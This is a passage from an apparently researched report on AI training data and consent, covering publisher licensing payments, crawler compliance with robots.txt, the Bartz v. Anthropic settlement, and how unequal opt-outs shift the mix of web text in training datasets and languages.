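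The best evidence of payments to small sites comes from a Google pilot that pays about 100 publishers when their pages shape its AI answers. *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* (Rijo, 2026) summarises an investigation of the pilot by The Information. One early participant earns more than $1 million a year, and a later one had received $50,000 to $60,000 in total. Several small sites had received less than $1,000 over several months, and for some small and midsize participants the payments were under 0.1% of their advertising revenue. Sites about niche subjects with loyal readers, such as anime and gaming, tended to do better, so size isn't the only factor. Participants told The Information that they did not know how Google calculates the amounts.

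ProRata, a company that builds AI search boxes for publishers' websites, promises to share half of its revenue with the publishers whose content goes into an answer. It told the Reuters Institute that its agreements cover almost 1,500 publications. Kelly said in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, ProRata had not yet paid its publishers.

None of this money is clearly for training, and the market is moving further away from paying for it. In July 2026, Cloudflare began turning pay per crawl into pay per use, in which a site earns money when its content appears in an AI search result. Conroy's *Making AI search smarter* explains that a crawler may fetch a page once and use it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it, and calls the new system an experiment. Counting uses makes sense for answers but not for training, because nobody can count how often a model relies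 on one drawing among billions.

Automated payment, like robots.txt, depends on controlling the website. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) points out that every existing system that enforces a price requires the site to send its traffic through a particular company. It proposes a way for any server to charge crawlers directly, and a test version added less than a millisecond to each request. This would free site owners from the intermediary, but the payment would still go to whoever runs the site. A forum that charged crawlers for a page with the illustrator's reposted drawing would keep the money.

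### Blocking first and selling later

A large publisher can use an opt-out as a bargaining tool by blocking a crawler and offering to unblock it for a fee. Some appear to have done this, since 484 popular sites had lifted their restrictions on GPTBot by October 2024. According to *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, the sites' owners include Dotdash Meredith (People, Investopedia), Condé Nast (The New Yorker, Wired) and Stack Exchange, which had all announced deals with OpenAI. A blog post from the same month confirmed that The Atlantic and Vox Media had removed their restrictions because of their partnerships.

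Changes in these files can also reveal deals before the companies announce them. More than ten sites owned by Future, the publisher of TechRadar, removed their GPTBot rule in May 2024 and changed nothing else in the file. In August, Future's chief executive said the company had no partnership with OpenAI, but the two companies announced one in December. Future may already have been in talks with OpenAI in May, or it may have wanted to appear in ChatGPT.

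Publishers lift blocks when they sign deals, but this timing doesn't show that blocking raised the price or led OpenAI to negotiate. OpenAI might have approached these companies for their archives even if they hadn't blocked it. Blocking is also much less useful to a small site seeking a deal. A developer would hardly notice the loss of 400 drawings, so the illustrator's refusal may keep the drawings out of training but is unlikely to prompt an offer.

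### Who receives the money inside a deal

A licence fee goes to the rights holder, and whether the author receives any of it depends on the contract between the two. The book publisher HarperCollins asked each author for permission, left out those who declined, and offered half of the $5,000 fee for a three-year licence. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, welcomed the request for consent but thought half was too little, because the developer wanted the author's text and not the publisher's services.

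In academic publishing, Informa, the owner of Taylor & Francis, sold Microsoft access to its content in 2024 for an initial fee of more than $10 million. Many Taylor & Francis authors complained that nobody had consulted them, and the publisher replied that it would pay royalties according to their contracts. Cambridge University Press asked its authors to opt in before it licensed their books. Depending on the publisher, the novelist from the constructed examples might therefore get a choice and several thousand dollars a book, or only receive royalties without being asked.

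Newspapers usually own what their staff write, so they can license it without asking the writers. Le Monde is an exception in sharing the proceeds with its journalists, who receive 25% of the revenue from its deals with OpenAI and Perplexity. *The Economics of AI Training Data* describes it as the first publisher to share AI revenue with journalists directly.

Jia and colleagues found a revenue share for creators in only six of their 73 deals, and only one of those six had a public amount, $2,500. They conclude that documented royalties round to zero, but a publisher can pay royalties under old contracts without mentioning them in a press release. Authors whose publisher discloses neither the fee nor the formula cannot check whether they received their share. Platforms that sell their users' posts generally have no contract that entitles those users to anything.

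### Whether publishers can bargain at all

In his opinion in *Like Company v Google*, the EU case about Gemini's news summaries, Szpunar writes that his reading of the law gives publishers "a strong bargaining position" because chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel replies that bargaining strength depends on each side's outside option (what it can do if talks fail), which Szpunar never examines. A publisher that blocks Google's crawler may lose the search traffic that brings in most of its readers, while Google can use another publisher's article about the same event. Schrepel adds that five competition authorities have looked at negotiations between publishers and Google since 2020, that none found publishers able to bargain, and that Szpunar cites none of the five.

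His point about search is stronger for answers than for training, because site owners can use Google-Extended to refuse training without leaving search. But his point about substitutes may apply even more to training. Someone who asks about this morning's election result needs a current report, while a model can learn French grammar from almost any newspaper.

Small publishers have particular reason to worry about failed licensing talks. According to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), visits from search engines fell by 60% over two years at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 daily page views, compared with 22% at the largest. A site that has already lost most of its search traffic has less to lose by blocking crawlers, but it also has less income while it waits for a better offer.

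Copyright owners' organisations say the market is real and growing. Copyright Alliance, an American lobby group, calls licensing markets "robust and expanding" in *AI Licensing* (2025), a regularly updated list. The group has a legal motive to say so, because American courts consider lost licensing income when they decide whether a use is fair. But independent sources support the claim. Digiday's *Publishers cautiously count AI licensing as notable revenue amid programmatic strain* found that licensing had begun to contribute noticeably to publishers' growth in early 2026. Cloudflare counted more than 50 major agreements in the year to mid-2026, according to IT Brief, and Condé Nast has since signed a multi-year deal with Meta (Davies, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, 2026).

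This growth contradicts the claim that nobody will pay for training data or news, but it is consistent with Schrepel's argument, because large publishers can sign more deals while small ones have no bargaining power. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent Australian publisher Man of Many, says in AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026) that other publishers wrongly treat News Corp's contract with OpenAI as a normal result. Radsch is more hopeful and argues that publishers have more power than they realize, because AI systems will get worse if the supply of good new writing dries up. That is true of publishers as a group, but AI developers wouldn't notice a shortage if a single publisher refused.

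### The advantage for rich developers

High prices and negotiating costs also affect which AI companies can buy licenses. Christian Peukert argues in ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) that developers now have to compete for training data before they can compete with their models. A company with better data attracts more users, who help it improve, while a newcomer has neither. Exclusive contracts would make this worse because newcomers couldn't buy the same material at all.

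Truly exclusive deals seem to be less common than the argument suggests. *The Economics of AI Training Data* classifies News Corp's contract with OpenAI as exclusive, yet News Corp later sold its content to Meta, so the exclusivity was either limited or temporary. Le Monde licensed its content to both OpenAI and Perplexity. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) notes that smaller AI companies are making similar deals. Price is probably a bigger barrier than exclusivity. Meta can afford $50 million a year for one publisher's content, but a startup that needed ten such licences would have to raise $500 million a year before it could train a model.

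Small rights holders also have an interest in this, since a seller with only three or four possible buyers has to take what they offer. Kristelia García proposes compulsory licences in ProMarket's *AI Content Licensing*, so that startups could use the same material as the largest developers. Rights holders would be paid without having to negotiate, but they could no longer refuse.

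## Whose refusal is respected, and who can act when it is not?

In tests, most of the large AI companies' training crawlers obeyed robots.txt, even on small, little-known websites. Programs that fetch pages for chatbot users did so less reliably, and scrapers that hid their identity mostly ignored the file. If a developer copies a work anyway, the rights holder has to discover the copying and then needs the money and paperwork for a legal claim. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, payment from the $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books depended on registration with the U.S. Copyright Office.

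### How crawlers responded to a refusal

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* tested whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt, using two small websites with ordinary text and pictures. One site's robots.txt file excluded every crawler, and the other's excluded AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited uninvited between September 2024 and March 2025, and seven obeyed the file. ByteDance's Bytespider read the file and copied pages anyway. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for OpenAI's chatbot, visited once and did not read the file.

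The researchers also asked AI assistants to visit the sites. ChatGPT's and Meta's own assistants read the file and stayed out, but apps that other companies had built for ChatGPT's store generally did not. The study traced these apps to 23 crawlers. One obeyed the file, and 20 never requested it.

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) studied traffic to 36 of their university's websites over 40 days and identified 130 bots by the names they declared. On one busy site, they replaced the robots.txt file every two weeks with a stricter version. They first asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, then limited them to one section of the site, and finally banned all but eight. A banned bot was allowed to fetch only robots.txt, so the researchers measured its compliance as the share of its requests that went to that file.

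| Crawler | Purpose | Result in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* | Compliance with full ban in Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Training | Obeyed | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Training | Obeyed | 100% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | Training | Did not obey | 3% |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | AI search | Obeyed | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | Search and training | Obeyed | 4% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | AI search | Did not visit | 20% |
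| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Assistant | Obeyed when prompted | 100% |

The two studies have conflicting findings on Applebot, possibly because of the exemptions. According to Apple's documentation, Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot if a file names Googlebot but not Applebot, and the university's file allowed Googlebot. Impostors may have committed some of the other violations, since any scraper can call itself Applebot or Bytespider.

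Across all types of bot, 62% of requests complied with the 30-second delay and only 26% with the full ban. Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. But many bots already waited 30 seconds before anyone asked them to, which makes the delay rule look more effective than it was. GPTBot may also have been using an outdated copy of the file at first, since its compliance was only 31% when the file limited it to one section, then 100% under the full ban two weeks later.

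Programs that don't identify themselves as AI crawlers are a bigger problem. Headless browsers, which run without a screen and are common scraping tools, complied with the full ban in 1% of requests. Neither study could show whether any of these scrapers were collecting training data.

The results for assistants are already out of date. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) reports that the programs OpenAI and xAI use to fetch pages for their assistants do not honour robots.txt. A company can argue that such a program acts for one person, as a browser does, and that robots.txt was meant for crawlers. The paper counters that an assistant passes the page to software instead of showing it to the user, so robots.txt arguably applies.

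This dispute also matters for training. OpenAI says it does not train directly on pages its assistant fetches, but *Somesite I Used To Crawl* points out that text from those pages could end up in training data if a company trains on its users' conversations. Site owners cannot check whether this has happened.

### Active blocking

Active blocking does not depend on the crawler's cooperation. A site owner sends the site's traffic through a network company such as Cloudflare, whose servers inspect each request before it reaches the site. They can compare the visitor's declared name with a list of crawlers, check whether its internet address belongs to the company it claims to represent, and look for behaviour typical of automated programs. If they identify an unwanted crawler, they can return an error, set a puzzle or serve fake pages.

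Cloudflare offers its AI-blocking option to all customers, including those on the free plan. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* tested it by sending requests under hundreds of crawler names and found that it blocked 17 AI crawlers. In October 2024, just after the option's launch, only 107 of the 1,875 popular Cloudflare sites that the researchers could classify had switched it on. Those 107 sites were twice as likely as the others to exclude AI crawlers in robots.txt.

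The newspaper group from the constructed examples could easily set this up. The radio archive's volunteers could use the free plan if they control their domain name and someone knows how to redirect its traffic. The illustrator would need the hosting company to do it, as some hosting companies already do. ArtStation gave artists no control over robots.txt but challenged every automated visitor with a puzzle. An artist there may have had better protection than one who had turned on Squarespace's robots.txt setting.

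Active blocking also has gaps. Because Google and Apple use the same crawlers for search and training, owners who want to refuse only training still need robots.txt. Cloudflare did not publish the list of crawlers it blocked, so customers could not see which ones were missing. Some crawlers also try to avoid detection. Chowdhury cites Cloudflare's 2025 finding that Perplexity used undeclared names and changed networks to fetch pages from sites that had refused its crawler.

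Active blocking, like robots.txt, protects only the site that uses it, so it would not have kept pirated copies of the novelist's books out of a training set.

### Finding out that a work was used

Site owners can learn about copying from their server logs, which record each visitor's declared name and internet address. A log can show that GPTBot fetched a page, but not that OpenAI trained a model on it. It also does not show how often an assistant used the page, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reuse fetched pages across different users' accounts, according to *Fetch, Read, Reuse*. People whose work appears on other people's sites usually have no access to the logs.

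Under the European Commission's template for the AI Act's training-data summaries, companies must name the large public datasets they used. For pages they crawled themselves, they must list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies can list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Models on the market before August 2025 do not need a summary until August 2027.

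A personal website with 400 drawings would almost certainly be among the 90% of domains that a large company can leave out of the summary. If the drawings are on a portfolio company's domain, the summary might name that domain but wouldn't show whose pictures the developer took. The names of datasets are more useful to the illustrator, who could search the public datasets for the addresses of the drawings. But this search would miss copies on sites the illustrator doesn't know about.

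Authors can also use a search tool published by *The Atlantic* to check whether LibGen, a pirate library, lists their books, but a match does not prove that a particular developer downloaded the book. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025) explains that the magazine compiled its data in March 2025, but Anthropic had finished its downloads by August 2022.

In the *Bartz* lawsuit, Anthropic had to give the plaintiffs' lawyers about 7 million files, which the lawyers used to compile a searchable list of books eligible for the settlement, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. Most authors on that list could not have obtained this evidence themselves, and they learned that Anthropic had their books because three other writers had sued.

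### The Bartz settlement

Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025, the court ruled that training on books was fair use but allowed claims over pirated copies to proceed. The parties settled that summer, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) approves a settlement that requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated copies and pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each eligible work. The amount per work is four times the usual legal minimum of $750.

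Class members give up claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books but keep claims over what its models produce and over anything it does later, so the settlement does not license future training. Anthropic states that it did not use the two pirate libraries to train any commercially released language model. The $3,000 payment is therefore compensation for piracy, not a market price for training on a book.

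To qualify, a book had to be among the files Anthropic downloaded from LibGen or PiLiMi, two pirate libraries. It needed an ISBN or an ASIN (Amazon's product number). It also had to be registered with the U.S. Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication.

The final list contained 482,460 works, about 7% of the number of files Anthropic copied. The files included duplicates, so this percentage is not the share of authors covered. The Authors Guild says that the lawyers also removed foreign editions, books without an ISBN or ASIN, and many books not registered in time. It gives no figures for each group, so the number of different books excluded only because of late or missing registration is unknown.

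By 16 April 2026, rights holders had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list in the *Bartz* settlement. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), a post on a blog that warns writers about bad deals, cites estimates that fewer than 10% of eligible people claim in a typical class action. But the *Bartz* figure counts works rather than people, and a publisher could file for thousands of books at once, so it does not show how many authors took part.

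The novelist Courtney Milan calculated that $3,127 remained for each claimed work after lawyers' fees and other costs. For most books, the author and publisher split the money equally by default, though claimants can agree on different shares. For educational books, the split follows the contract. If the publisher no longer has the rights, the author can claim the full amount.

Half is much more than most authors earn from the sale of a book, but many still objected to sharing compensation for the theft of their writing with publishers. Large publishers also collect half of many more payments than individual authors do. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, so it would receive about $21 million at $1,500 each.

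Three law firms appealed over legal fees in August. A class member also appealed, partly over the exclusion of unregistered books. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website nevertheless listed the first payments for the week of 23 November, at about 70% of each award. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* that the money arrived that week, at $2,203.56 per work. The rest is due after Anthropic makes its final deposit. Claimants who disagree about how to split a book's award will also have to wait.

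### Which of the four examples would have qualified

Only the novelist had a realistic chance of being paid. If Anthropic had downloaded all ten books and the publisher had registered them in time, they would earn about $30,000, and the novelist would receive half. If the publisher had registered only six, the novelist would receive about $9,000. A publisher outside the United States might not have registered any, because most countries do not require registration.

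The newspaper group would have received nothing for its articles, though it could have claimed for any eligible books it had published. The illustrator's drawings and the archive's recordings were not books, so better paperwork would not have made them eligible.

Even people whose writing appeared in an eligible book could be excluded from the settlement. The Authors Guild says that a translator paid only a flat fee had no claim, because the settlement covered people with a continuing right to royalties. A writer with a short story in an anthology probably had no claim either, because the story would have needed its own registration and ISBN or ASIN, and the publisher's registration normally covered the anthology as a collection.

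### Registration as a condition of payment

Registration made it possible to handle nearly half a million works in one case. American courts presume that the facts in a registration certificate are correct if the owner registered the work within five years of publication. The plaintiffs' lawyers therefore did not have to use old contracts to prove who owned every book. Registration numbers and ISBNs also gave both sides a fixed list of works, so Anthropic knew which claims it had settled and authors knew whether to file a claim.

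The records also helped to find the owners. According to the District Court, the administrator combined the records with information from publishers, writers' organisations and commercial databases, then sent notices to potential owners. For 99.5% of the works, notices were sent that did not bounce. A class open to anyone who said they owned a downloaded book would have produced more disputed claims and made owners harder to contact.

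Under American law, a copyright owner who registered in time can ask for statutory damages, which range from hundreds of dollars to $150,000 a work and do not require proof of loss. Other owners have to prove what the copying cost them, which might be little more than the price of one e-book. The class's lawyers could use the threat of large statutory damages to negotiate a settlement, and unregistered books would have added little to that threat.

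The argument against registration is that it often excluded people for something they did not control. Publishers usually register books on authors' behalf, but some never did. One author told Writer Beware that a publisher's failure to register three of her books cost her about $4,500, and that the publisher would still receive half the payment for the two it had registered. Macmillan has promised to pay authors what they lost because it failed to register their books, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). The blog knew of no other publisher that had done so.

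The rule is particularly hard on foreign authors. An international treaty, the Berne Convention, gives authors copyright without registration, so a novelist in Italy had little reason to register with the US Copyright Office. Several Italian publishers unsuccessfully asked the court to add books to the list.

Even some people who did register lost money, because the list counts each registration number as one work, although one registration can cover several books. Courthouse News Service's *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement* (2026) reports a class member's objection that this undercounted eligible works. An author who had saved on fees by registering several books together could receive only one payment for all of them.

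The practical arguments support the ISBN rule better than the registration rule. An ISBN can be used to find a book among 7 million files even if its copyright was never registered, and a publishing contract can prove who owns the rights. A settlement could in principle have paid a smaller sum for unregistered books after checking their contracts. That would have cost more to administer, and Anthropic had little reason to agree to it because statutory damages were unavailable for those books.

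Owners of books not on the list can still sue Anthropic. In *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026), Authors Alliance expects that some will, and notes that the publisher Chicken Soup for the Soul and the journalist John Carreyrou have brought separate cases. For most people left out, this right has little practical value, because a lawyer would have to work for years on a claim that might be worth a few dollars. The court credited the *Bartz* lawyers with more than 34,000 hours, and an author who did not register the copyright in time generally cannot recover legal fees even after winning.

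Class members who wanted to bring their own case had to leave the settlement by 9 February 2026. Owners of 1,802 works did so. The Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel heard about the settlement from a friend one day after the deadline. She told the court that the notice came without a Spanish translation and that she could not understand it. She then had a stroke and submitted her request to leave in late March. The judge accepted it, but rejected a request from an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills who had received several notices and waited until June.

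## Does unequal refusal change what models learn and the norms they express?

Unequal refusal has probably changed the mix of news in web datasets, but no published study appears to show that it has changed a model's values. For that to happen, some groups have to refuse more often than others, and developers have to honour enough refusals to alter the training data. The altered data then has to change the values or norms the model expresses, not only what it knows. The evidence is strong on who refuses and gets weaker at every later step.

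### Who refuses

The biggest sources of training text refuse crawlers much more often than ordinary websites do. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) audited the sites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public text datasets made from Common Crawl's archive. It compared the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to each dataset with a random sample of domains found in all three. By April 2024, 26.5% of the top domains had a robots.txt file that fully barred at least one major AI or archiving crawler, compared with 3.4% of the random sample. Among the 100 largest sources, the figure was 38.4%.

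These groups also publish different things. Half of the top domains were news sites or periodicals, and about a quarter had a paywall. In the random sample, 71% were organisational or personal sites, and fewer than 2% had a paywall. So the gap is partly between businesses that sell their writing and everyone else, much like the popularity gap in Lawenda's national data.

Reputable news sites refuse AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using lists compiled from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates outlets for accuracy and political leaning. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites and 9.1% of the misinformation sites fully barred at least one AI crawler. About a quarter of the misinformation sites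 had no such file, so the rates for all working sites are closer to 58% and 7%. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, the rates had been 23% and 4.6%.

Popularity explains some of this gap, since four of the 14 most popular misinformation sites barred an AI crawler. Attention to the subject probably matters too. In July 2024, a month after press reports that Perplexity's crawler was ignoring robots.txt, 26 reputable sites replaced a partial restriction on that crawler with a full ban. (So many changes in one month may also mean that some of the sites share an owner.)

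The gap between reputable and misinformation sites nearly disappeared when the researchers requested pages under the name ClaudeBot, which 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused to serve. Under the name Anthropic-AI, the rates were 18.0% and 10.2%. Only one of the 56 misinformation sites that blocked both names also barred them in robots.txt, so security services may have done much of the blocking without the site owners deciding anything about AI.

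Political leaning is harder to interpret. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) checked 3,668 outlets rated by the same organisation. They found that 58.0% of the neutral outlets disallowed GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of the left-leaning ones and 4.1% of the right-leaning ones, which suggests that refusals would shift training data to the right.

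But their second measure shows almost no difference between left and right. They scored about 15,200 websites by whether registered Democrats or registered Republicans had shared links to them on Twitter. GPTBot was barred by 18.5% of sites with balanced audiences, 7.3% of those with strongly Democratic audiences and 7.0% of those with strongly Republican ones. In September 2022, before GPTBot existed, balanced and partisan sites barred Common Crawl's crawler at almost the same low rate. On both measures, sites at the political centre refuse more than those at the extremes. Whether sites on the right refuse less than those on the left depends on which measure is used.

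### What the gap could do to a dataset

These rates could change the mix of text in a dataset. Suppose one contains 100 units of text from reputable news sites and 10 from misinformation sites, a ratio of 10 to 1. If 60% of the first group and 9.1% of the second withdraw, 40 units and about 9 units remain, and the ratio falls to 4.4 to 1. If licensing deals then restore half of the withdrawn reputable text, the ratio rises to 7.7 to 1.

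| Assumption | Reputable news left | Misinformation left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody refuses | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Barring any AI crawler removes a site | 40 | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| Only barring GPTBot removes a site | 47.5 | 9.5 | 5.0 |
| Only barring CCBot removes a site | 51.7 | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Barring any AI crawler removes a site, but licences restore half of the lost news | 70 | 9.1 | 7.7 |

The starting amounts are invented, and the 4.4 is too pessimistic for any single developer because Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues counted a site as blocking if it barred at least one of 63 crawlers. A newspaper that bars only Perplexity's crawler is still open to OpenAI and Common Crawl. The rows for GPTBot and CCBot are therefore more realistic.

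The calculation also counts a newspaper with two million articles the same as a weekly with two thousand. Because the largest sources refuse most often, the share of news text lost could be higher than the share of sites lost. But archived pages and copies on other sites remain, which makes the loss smaller.

Even a large change in this ratio may leave most of a dataset unchanged. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimate that in 2020, outlets with a high accuracy rating supplied only 0.46% of the text in FineWeb, a public dataset of cleaned English pages from Common Crawl. Refusals by news publishers matter most for subjects that few other sites cover.

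### What has happened to the datasets

Longpre and colleagues estimated that 5–7% of the tokens (words and word fragments) in their three datasets came from sites that had fully barred a crawler by April 2024, up from about 1% in mid-2023. The share was 20–33% among the largest sources, and nearly 45% for news sites within that group. They forecast that refusals would cover another 2–4% of all tokens within a year.

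A Swiss project later had to remove such text in practice when building Apertus, a family of open language models developed mainly at two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe how the team collected robots.txt files in January 2025 and applied them to everything in the archive since 2013, so if a site barred AI crawlers in 2025, its pages from 2015 were also removed. This removed about 8% of the English tokens, roughly what the earlier forecast implied, and about 4% of those in other languages.

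These percentages omit sites that barred Common Crawl's crawler before its first visit, because those sites never entered the archive. In Lawenda's Slovak sample, 2.75% of the sites missing from the Common Crawl list barred its crawler, compared with 0.35% of the sites on the list. Other opt-outs were about equally common in both groups. As a result, the list missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs.

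The Slovak figure counts sites, not text, and may not hold in other countries. But any estimate that starts from an archive leaves out pages that earlier refusals kept from being collected. This applies to the Apertus team's 8%, because the team could remove only pages that Common Crawl had collected. The team also checked only the largest domains, and kept a site's text if it could not retrieve the site's robots.txt file.

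Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured how the mix of sources in FineWeb changed between 2020 and 2025. The share of text from high-accuracy outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. The partisan percentages probably cover only text from sites with a political score, since partisan sites could hardly supply almost a third of the English web. The partisan increase is much larger in other figures from the same paper, so its direction is more reliable than its size. The researchers do not claim that refusals caused it, and partisan sites may just have published more.

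Government-funded media give better evidence because the timing is clearer. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million articles by state and public media, from independent broadcasters such as the BBC to state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT. In English web crawls, the state-controlled outlets' share of these articles rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

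Most of that increase came in two jumps with different causes. In 2016, controlled outlets more than doubled their pages while independent ones held steady, so refusals did not cause that jump. In late 2024, the independent outlets' pages fell to a fraction of their earlier number, while the controlled outlets' pages changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers opting out of crawling. They infer the cause from page counts, but it is hard to think of another reason why independent broadcasters in several countries would lose so many pages from the archive at once. Their "controlled" and "independent" labels date from 2025, but the share still rises from 33% to 82% with the 2022 labels.

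The state-controlled share of state and public media rose to 93% mainly because independent outlets fell from about 0.22% of English pages in 2013 to 0.01% in 2025. Controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%. These estimates multiply each group's share of state and public media by that media's share of English pages, which fell from 0.36% to 0.19%. Training data from recent crawls therefore contains only slightly more state-controlled media than before, but almost no independent public broadcasting.

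None of this has visibly lowered the general quality of web text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored samples of FineWeb with the software that FineWeb's makers use to find educational pages. The share of text classified as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

### Who leaves, who returns and who stays

Large publishers can withdraw their text from training data and return it on their own terms. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, The Times, Bild, the Washington Post and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked other companies', a pattern they attribute to licensing deals. Such a deal returns the text to one developer, but not to Common Crawl or to the universities and small companies that depend on Common Crawl because they cannot afford licences.

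The skew therefore differs between developers. In April 2024, websites refused OpenAI more than any other company. Longpre and colleagues found that 25.9% of the text from C4's largest sources came from sites that fully barred OpenAI's crawlers, and only 4.1% from sites that barred Meta's. They suspect that many site owners did not know about the smaller companies' crawlers or could not keep their lists up to date. OpenAI has since paid for access to some of the text it lost, so the current balance may be quite different.

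People who cannot refuse stay in the data without payment, and their share of it grows as others leave. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing the pages of refusing sites from an educational dataset slightly lowered the proportion of news articles and slightly raised the proportion of personal blogs. This runs against the common worry that unequal consent will make people with few resources disappear from what models learn. The illustrator from the constructed examples, whose host offers no setting for AI crawlers, becomes slightly more prominent in the training data because others can refuse and she cannot.

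Unequal refusal could even improve the models, because blogs and small organisations' websites may contain a wider range of opinions than national newspapers do. It is still a poor outcome for a blogger who wanted to refuse, and a developer cannot treat a group's presence in the data as a sign that its members consented.

Some publishers want their text in the training data, perhaps including the misinformation sites that explicitly welcomed OpenAI's crawler. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also found five misinformation sites whose files granted partial access to 16 AI crawlers. Most misinformation sites have no rule about AI. Their owners may hope to influence chatbots, or may never have thought about AI crawlers. Governments also have a motive to get their text into training data, and their outlets are usually free to read and publish in many languages.

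A site that refuses training may also remain available to a chatbot through search. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) follows 22,000 sites that had already barred AI crawlers and finds that they stayed in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, after Google let them opt out. They probably stayed because a citation in a summary brings visibility and some clicks, while a site that leaves loses its place to a competitor.

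With retrieval, a user who asks about yesterday's election may get an answer based on reputable reporting, even if the model never trained on the newspaper that published it. This reduces the harm from skewed training data for current events, but it helps less with questions that a model answers from what it has already learned, such as how to settle a family quarrel. Retrieval can also add a slant. When Li and colleagues gave models one country's state media to consult about a territorial dispute, the answers moved towards that country's claims.

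### Small languages

In a small language, one organisation's refusal can remove as large a share of the text as all refusals in English combined. Li and colleagues calculated how much of each language's web data comes from state and public media. The share was 0.2% for Chinese and 1.0% for Russian, but 17.8% for Uyghur, 7.7% for Nynorsk (one of the two written forms of Norwegian), 6.8% for Māori and 6.4% for Scottish Gaelic. If the public broadcasters behind the Nynorsk pages refused and developers also deleted the archived copies, Nynorsk would lose nearly 8% of its pages. Apertus lost about the same proportion of its English text to all refusing English sites combined.

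What remains after such a refusal depends on who else publishes in the language. None of the Nynorsk, Māori or Gaelic pages came from state-controlled outlets, so a refusal would remove independent journalism. In Khmer, 85% of the state and public media pages came from state-controlled outlets, and in Belarusian 60% did. A government that uses its media to spread its views has little reason to refuse crawlers, while independent journalists writing in the same language may well want to. However, the "state-controlled" label also covers broadcasters funded by the American government, such as Radio Free Asia, so a high share of controlled media does not necessarily mean that a single government's view dominates.

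A platform's default could have a similar effect. Lawenda raises the possibility that a few vendors' settings influence how much Czech, Slovak and Hungarian text remains for training, but his data do not measure this. Shoptet's default has probably had only a modest effect on Czech so far, because it covers online shops, whose text mostly describes products.

Shoptet's line also leaves Common Crawl free to copy the shops, so their text is left out of training data only if a developer looks for the line. A filter like the one for Apertus, which searched for the names of barred crawlers, would have missed it. A default would affect a language's training data far more if most bloggers or local newspapers in that language used one host, and if the host barred the crawlers themselves.

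A single rights holder's consent or refusal can substantially change how much training text is available in a language with little text online. The community radio archive's 180,000 pages of transcript would be a negligible addition in English, but if the archive's language had a million pages online, the transcripts would add 18%. They would also show how people have spoken to one another over forty years, which web pages in the language may not.

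On average, refusals have so far cost other languages less than English. The 4% that Apertus lost outside English was half the English figure.

### Models trained without the refused pages

Fan and colleagues tested whether refusals change a model by training two small language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, that differed only in whether their data included the refused pages. One was trained on FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that software rates as educational. The other was trained on the same dataset without pages from sites that barred AI crawlers in January 2025, which left 8% fewer tokens to draw on. Both models were trained on 100 billion tokens.

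The two models had practically the same general knowledge. On average across ten standard tests, the model trained with the refused pages scored 42.5% and the one trained without them scored 42.8%. A third model, trained without the pages of 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had refused, scored 42.6%.

Copies explain much of this. Pages that shared a run of 50 words with an article from the New York Times's website made up 0.354% of the full dataset and 0.267% of the filtered one, so about three quarters of that share survived. The researchers read a selection of the surviving pages, and many were republished articles. Honoring the newspaper's refusal had removed its website from the data but left much of its reporting. The filtered model did learn a little less from the newspaper, answering 27.5% of questions about its articles correctly, compared with 28.9% for the model trained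 on the full dataset.

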